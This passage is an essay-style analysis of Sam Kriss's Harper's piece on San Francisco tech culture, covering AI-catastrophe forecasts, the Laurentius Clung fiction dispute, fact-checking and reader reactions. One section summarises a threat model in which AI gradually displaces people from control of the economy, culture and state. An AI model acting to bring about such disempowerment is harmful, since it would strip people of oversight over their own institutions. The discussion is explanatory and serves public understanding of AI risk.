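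Kriss's portrait of the rationalists is somewhat relevant to whether AI will be catastrophic, and Bayes's theorem shows how much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, then learns that a circle of clever people in Berkeley is convinced of it. If the circle had an 80 percent chance of coming to believe this if it were true, and a 40 percent chance if it were false, the reader should go up to about 18 percent. Now suppose Kriss persuades the reader that these people live in one another's houses, love grand theories and would have believed it with 80 percent probability either way. Their conviction is then no evidence at all, and the reader goes back to 10 percent. The essay's details about termites and crackers can't lower the figure further. For that, Kriss would have to show that the rationalists are more likely to believe in a catastrophe when none is coming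 than when one is.

Kriss would also have to account for people who don't fit his portrait. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three Toronto researchers who built AlexNet in 2012, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, both signed a 2023 public statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither came to this view through the Berkeley rationalist scene. Their opinion doesn't settle the matter, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks they are wrong. But readers who have stopped trusting the rationalists still have to consider Hinton's view separately.

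### The timetable and Kriss's own catastrophe

In the March 2026 interview with Will Stephenson, Kriss remarked that events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had already written the same thing in November 2025, when his best guess had moved to around 2030.

The authors have since moved their forecasts much earlier. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, reported in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that all of the update's authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

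The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow base for so large a change. They moved their dates later one year and earlier the next, and may well move them again. Still, Kriss counted a slow year against the scenario in March, so by his own reasoning a fast year has to count in its favour in November.

Kriss isn't an optimist, though. He told Stephenson about his own catastrophe scenario, in which people hand over first their knowledge and then their will to AI, and die out. This would only require people to keep doing what he saw in San Francisco's cafés, where customers were pasting their work out of ChatGPT. It wouldn't require a machine with bad goals, a race, or AI much more intelligent than it was when he spoke. Some AI safety researchers fear something similar. "Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025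 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI staging a coup.

Kulveit and his colleagues argued that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight, and would need them less once AI did these things. Kriss's version doesn't explain why helpless people would die out, since people can be helpless for a very long time without dying. A commenter in ramimac's thread imagined the Earth as a spaceship whose builders made its systems to maintain themselves forever, and whose passengers have forgotten how any of it works. The passengers are helpless but still alive. They would die out only if the ship broke down, if it stopped being run for their benefit, or if they lost interest in having children. Alexander fears the second of these.

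## Satire, invented sources and whether the portrait is fair

Kriss seldom argues with the people he met in San Francisco. He mostly presents them in ways that make them look absurd, and whether the essay is fair depends a good deal on how he does this.

At a bus stop, Kriss reads a poster for a company called Delve: "today, soc 2 is done before your ai girlfriend breaks up with you". SOC 2 is an audit of how well a firm protects its customers' data. Beneath the poster a man squats on the pavement with a glass pipe in his fingers, staring at nothing, and Kriss remarks that he doesn't know whether the man needed SOC 2 "any more than I did". Most of the joke is in the contrast between the poster and the man, but "any more than I did" also puts Kriss on the man's side, as another person the advertiser had no use for.

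Kriss's ignorance is partly an act. One admirer in ramimac's thread was amazed that a complete outsider could write as if he had lived in the scene for years. The pose also keeps him from explaining things. Another commenter did explain the poster, comparing it to Lockheed Martin's advertisements for the F-35 on the Washington subway. Almost no riders buy fighter jets, but a general or a member of Congress might be on board, and a decision by one of them can be worth billions. Delve presumably had the same idea on a smaller scale. Although this explanation does nothing for the man with the pipe, it makes the advertiser look fairly sensible.

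At other times Kriss writes like a naturalist. He says rationalists live in mounds like termites and places Roy Lee in a "possibly permanent overclass". In the passage that hsu.cy copied out, he says San Francisco used to draw "runaway children, artists, and freaks" and now draws agentic young men. The paragraph in Delight Springs sounds more like an encyclopedia. Kriss defines rationalism three times, each time as something smaller, ending with a network of friends and polycules (groups of people joined by overlapping romantic relationships). Then, in the same even tone, he makes the claim about acquiring knowledge that Scott Alexander had denied to the fact-checker, and a reader amused by the polycules will probably take it for background.

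Kriss also lets people condemn themselves. Lee tells him that it is "impossible to get fat at Cluely" because nothing there has any fat in it. Late one night Kriss finds Lee and most of the staff on one sofa, playing the video game Super Smash Bros. "We're all feminists here," Lee says, adding that they are usually up at four in the morning debating the struggles of women. Lee must have been joking, since he provokes people for a living and knew a journalist was in the room. In print, though, readers can easily mistake the line for stupidity, much as a remark about crackers reads differently if Alexander made it to a two-year-old.

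### "Individual intelligence will mean nothing"

Free indirect style causes more trouble. In ramimac's thread, one commenter took the paragraph on the coming bifurcation for Kriss's own opinion.

Kriss attributes the belief only once, calling it one of the "pervasive new doctrines of Silicon Valley", and then states the whole prediction as fact. He adds a dig of his own, that the tech industry "liked to think of itself as a meritocracy", and gives a figure for AI-written code at Google, which anyone can look up. He then returns to the doctrine without saying so, writing that "Individual intelligence will mean nothing once we have superhuman AI". He ends by telling everyone who works with reason or creativity that they "will be meat for the coltan mines". Coltan is an ore that yields a metal used in phones.

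The commenter had been enjoying the article until then. They wrote that believing this was "incredibly unwise" and would do more damage than AI itself, and they advised any impressionable students to learn to think critically and communicate well. Eight minutes later somebody suggested that the passage was sarcastic, and within another four minutes the commenter had agreed to give the article a second chance. By evening the commenter felt foolish but could no longer edit the post, so the attack stayed up.

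The people who corrected the commenter disagreed with each other about the passage. One thought Kriss was being sarcastic. Another thought he was seriously explaining the enthusiasts' logic, then undermining it later by showing what they were like. The second reading is better. If the passage were plain sarcasm, Kriss would be saying that intelligence is safe, but he worries about people handing their thinking over to machines.

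Neither reading quite explains the sentence about the coltan mines. Kriss is surely exaggerating a belief that people in the scene do hold, as it is hard to imagine a founder putting it to an investor that way. Readers therefore can't quote the sentence as his opinion, or as good evidence of what people in San Francisco say. The only indication of how many of them hold the belief, and how firmly, is the word "pervasive".

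A third commenter saw no point in repeating such phrases even to mock them, because repetition spreads them anyway. Something like this happened at the news aggregator Techmeme. Its headline *Interviews with Cluely's Roy Lee, Donald Boat, and other highly "agentic" young men* summed up the essay as reporting that agency was becoming "more valuable than technical skills in Silicon Valley". This isn't exactly a misreading, because Kriss does conclude that investors pay for agency, but the headline leaves out that he thinks they are foolish to do so.

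### Laurentius Clung

Kriss says in the essay that shortly before his trip he had a dispute with the rationalists over a story he had "failed to properly label as fiction". A reader in ramimac's thread asked which story he meant.

Kriss (2025) posted "The law that can be named is not the true law" on *Numb at the Lodge* on 13 July. Its subtitle lists secret societies, civil wars, the word of God and Palestine Action, a British protest group. According to *The Prophet and the Barbarians*, a long defence of Kriss by the novelist Thomas Peermohamed Lambert in Metropolitan Review, the piece attacked the British police for arresting elderly people at peaceful protests. It also digressed at length into the life of Laurentius Clung, a sixteenth-century theologian. The protests and arrests were real, but Kriss had made Clung up.

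Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Kriss had mixed fiction and non-fiction without marking where one turned into the other. He wrote that this can end with "false information stuck in somebody's head and propagating". Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive to rule the United States as a monarch, accused Kriss of inventing "his own genre of handmade slop". "Slop" is the usual word for worthless text churned out with AI.

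Kriss answered on 27 July with "Against truth", whose subtitle also lists rationalism, utilitarianism, AI "and Eliezer Yudkowsky in particular" as targets. He insisted that Clung had existed and cited two more authorities, Blaire G. Smellowicz and Ander van der Gunk.

Lambert, who was writing a doctorate at Oxford on Jorge Luis Borges, published his defence the following month. He thinks the two sides disagree about what writing is. In his account, rationalists treat it as a neutral way to pass on information, so they see a fake theologian as misinformation, while Kriss thinks that what a piece says can't be separated from how it says it, so no way of writing is neutral. Lambert also argues that a language model can now produce any number of real examples for any thesis, so finding some is no longer much of an achievement, and Kriss has turned from opinions to parables. Another of these parables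 is about Thomas Hooper Cooper, a Victorian political economist who is also fictional.

Most of this is right about Kriss but doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection. A reader can agree that form shapes content and still want to know whether there was a Clung. Yudkowsky isn't against fiction. He wrote a Harry Potter novel of some 600,000 words, which Lambert mocks, but readers knew it was fiction. Lambert's further claim, that Yudkowsky and Yarvin are recycling the identity politics of 2017, also fails, because those critics wanted to settle who was entitled to write about a subject, while Yudkowsky wanted to know which parts had happened.

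Borges is a mixed precedent. In 1936 he published "The Approach to Al-Mu'tasim", a review of a novel that didn't exist, in a book of essays. Readers thought the review was real, and he later recalled that a friend had tried to order the novel from London. The mistake is funny, as Borges thought, but it is also exactly what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

Readers don't need a label to spot the invention in the older pieces that Lambert admires. Kriss once reviewed a Batman film in the voice of a bat. Writing about a London café run by identical twins, he said he couldn't help positing "a grotesque, hidden, third brother". The invented theologian is easier to mistake for a real one, because the sixteenth century had many theologians with Latin names, and a reader who has just learned some true things about the police has no particular reason to doubt him.

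How much an invention matters depends on what it is for. The parable of the Good Samaritan doesn't need a real Samaritan. Clung needn't have existed either if he only illustrates a thought about law, but he must have if a reader takes him as evidence that people once held such a view. "Child's Play" depends on evidence of this kind, because Kriss generalises about investors and a generation from what particular people did and said in front of him. If he had invented Lee's sofa or Donald Boat's computer, the argument would lose its support.

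### What others can confirm

There is no sign that he invented either. *Harper's* presented the piece as reporting, and Alexander's reply shows that a fact-checker contacted at least one of the subjects. The magazine also once turned down an essay it had commissioned from John D'Agata, about a death in Las Vegas, because of factual inaccuracies. *The Believer* published it in 2010, after D'Agata and a fact-checker had spent years arguing over it.

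*Harper's* does print hybrids of fact and fiction, but it warns readers. Its December 2023 cover story was "The Hofmann Wobble" by the novelist Ben Lerner, whose narrator sets up hundreds of false accounts to manipulate Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and the assault on history* (2023), published in Wikipedia's own newspaper, the Signpost, points out that the narrator admits by his third sentence to remembering something "wrongly". On the last page Lerner explains that the story comes from a real project but that "all the facts have been altered". Even with these warnings, the Signpost's writer couldn't establish whether Lerner had really run the accounts, but decided that he probably had.

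The only known detail of the fact-checking on "Child's Play" is that the magazine overrode one denial from Alexander. Checkers can compare a quotation with a recording, but they have less power over a sweeping description of what a movement believes, because an author can defend it as his own judgement.

Plenty of the essay has outside support. Other visitors to San Francisco said the billboards baffled them too, and one commenter had watched a woman on a train drag text from ChatGPT into Microsoft Word, much as Kriss's café customers do. Lee's suspension and his funding were in the news before Kriss arrived. Sam Altman publicly agreed to buy Boat's computer.

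The dinner is the only scene for which someone else who was there has published an account. Alexander's corrections to it were small, and he wasn't certain of all of them. But they all concern one evening, and the other scenes probably contain a few slips of the same size. The other three subjects don't seem to have published corrections, but that is weak evidence that the essay is accurate, since Lee and Boat both benefit from attention and have little reason to complain.

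Some scenes rest on one person's word. The stories about Eric Zhu's bathroom and Boat's poker game with the arms manufacturers come from Zhu and Boat themselves, and the street scenes come from Kriss. In the opening, a man paces in front of an advertisement, chanting "This . . . is . . . necessary!" and swinging his arms up on the last word each time. The scene suits a satirist almost too well. Several readers in ramimac's thread immediately thought of "Disgustipated", a hidden track by the rock band Tool in which a preacher chants the same words. Nobody can now ask the man whether he was singing it, but if he was, the scene is easier to believe and much less eerie.

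Kriss's earlier travel writing gives some reason for caution. In a diary of his 2023 tour of China, which China Heritage quotes at length, he correctly explains that a hotel light switch was labelled "smallpox" because the Chinese for "ceiling" can also mean the disease. He also reports a theory that a demon hidden in Marx's notes killed Engels, which is plainly a joke. His account of trying to arrange a meeting in Shanghai with the philosopher Nick Land is harder to judge. He says he received in reply a table of kabbalistic calculations and the coordinates of his own home in London. Land is odd enough that this might have happened, but Kriss likes a good story and may have invented it.

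Doubts about the portrait of Lee concern its tone more than its facts. One commenter didn't trust it because Kriss seemed to dislike everyone he interviewed and to loathe Lee in particular. The almost tender passage on Lee's loneliness is evidence against that. Kriss's dislike of the rationalists is better documented. Less than two months before the trip on which Alexander gave him dinner, he published "Against truth", which opposes the whole rationalist movement by name.

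### The strangest people in the city

Even a reader who accepts every scene can object to Kriss's choice of subjects. A commenter in ramimac's thread accused him of finding "the strangest people & phenomena in San Francisco" and presenting them as a complete picture. The commenter wrote that the city's parks and brunch places are packed on sunny weekends, and thought that a tolerant city has to put up with a Juicero or a Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud, in order to get Twitter, Uber and Dropbox.

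Other readers argued about whether the old San Francisco was gone. One thought the tech industry had completely replaced it, and was sure that no one there had read *On the Road*. Someone in San Francisco replied that they had read it for college. Others said that the hippies had moved across the bay, and that people who spend all their time in tech don't notice the ones who stayed. Kriss may have missed them too, since he was there to write about the tech industry.

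The complaint about brunch is weak, because a report on start-ups needn't cover the city's parks. A stronger objection is that Kriss's subjects are odd even for start-ups. He has said himself that they are at the edge of the industry and that none of them trains AI, the technology that is supposed to be ending thought. Yet the subtitle is "Tech's new generation and the end of thinking", which overstates what the essay covers, and one of its subjects, Alexander, isn't young. Magazine editors often write subtitles, so the overstatement may not be Kriss's, but it is still part of the published essay.

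Even if Lee were the only founder of his kind in California, Andreessen Horowitz still looked at him and led a $15 million round, which shows what a leading investor is willing to fund. His case can't show how often investors do this or what most founders in their twenties are like. For that, Kriss would have needed some ordinary founders, and he would have had trouble finding them by his methods, which was more or less the objection at The Motte.

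### How readers took it

Readers on Hacker News mostly loved the prose. One compared the essay's subjects to the eccentrics in Thomas Pynchon's California novel *The Crying of Lot 49*, but found these real people further beyond parody. Another said that Kriss used common language to say common things, and did it well in a way that was hard to pin down. A reader at The Motte was laughing so hard by the time he reached Donald Boat that he expected to have to explain himself to his wife.

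The hostile comments were fewer and mostly about his manner. One called the essay turgid and contemptuous, and wondered why Hacker News valued it more than a curt dismissal of it. A more useful criticism was that Kriss never addresses why investors keep giving money to people who advertise themselves as con artists. His answer is the joke about Boat's computer, and he doesn't ask any investors.

Slashdot's editors introduced the essay as an exposé, and readers there argued about venture capital and hardly mentioned the writing. One asked what "some Harper's weekly writer who never ran a lemonade stand" could teach people with successful companies. A reply saying he was absolutely correct got the site's highest score, as did a mock pitch from a three-year-old founder seeking $20 million with a co-founder who hadn't been conceived yet.

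The press mostly ran excerpts from the essay and short notices about it. Many of the Hacker News commenters used it to discuss subjects they already cared about, such as wealth taxes, operating systems and the lack of fat in the diet at Cluely. One said they had had an AI summarise it.

Several people who admired the essay weren't persuaded by it. "I don't even agree with his point or pessimism," one of them wrote. "I just enjoy reading this."
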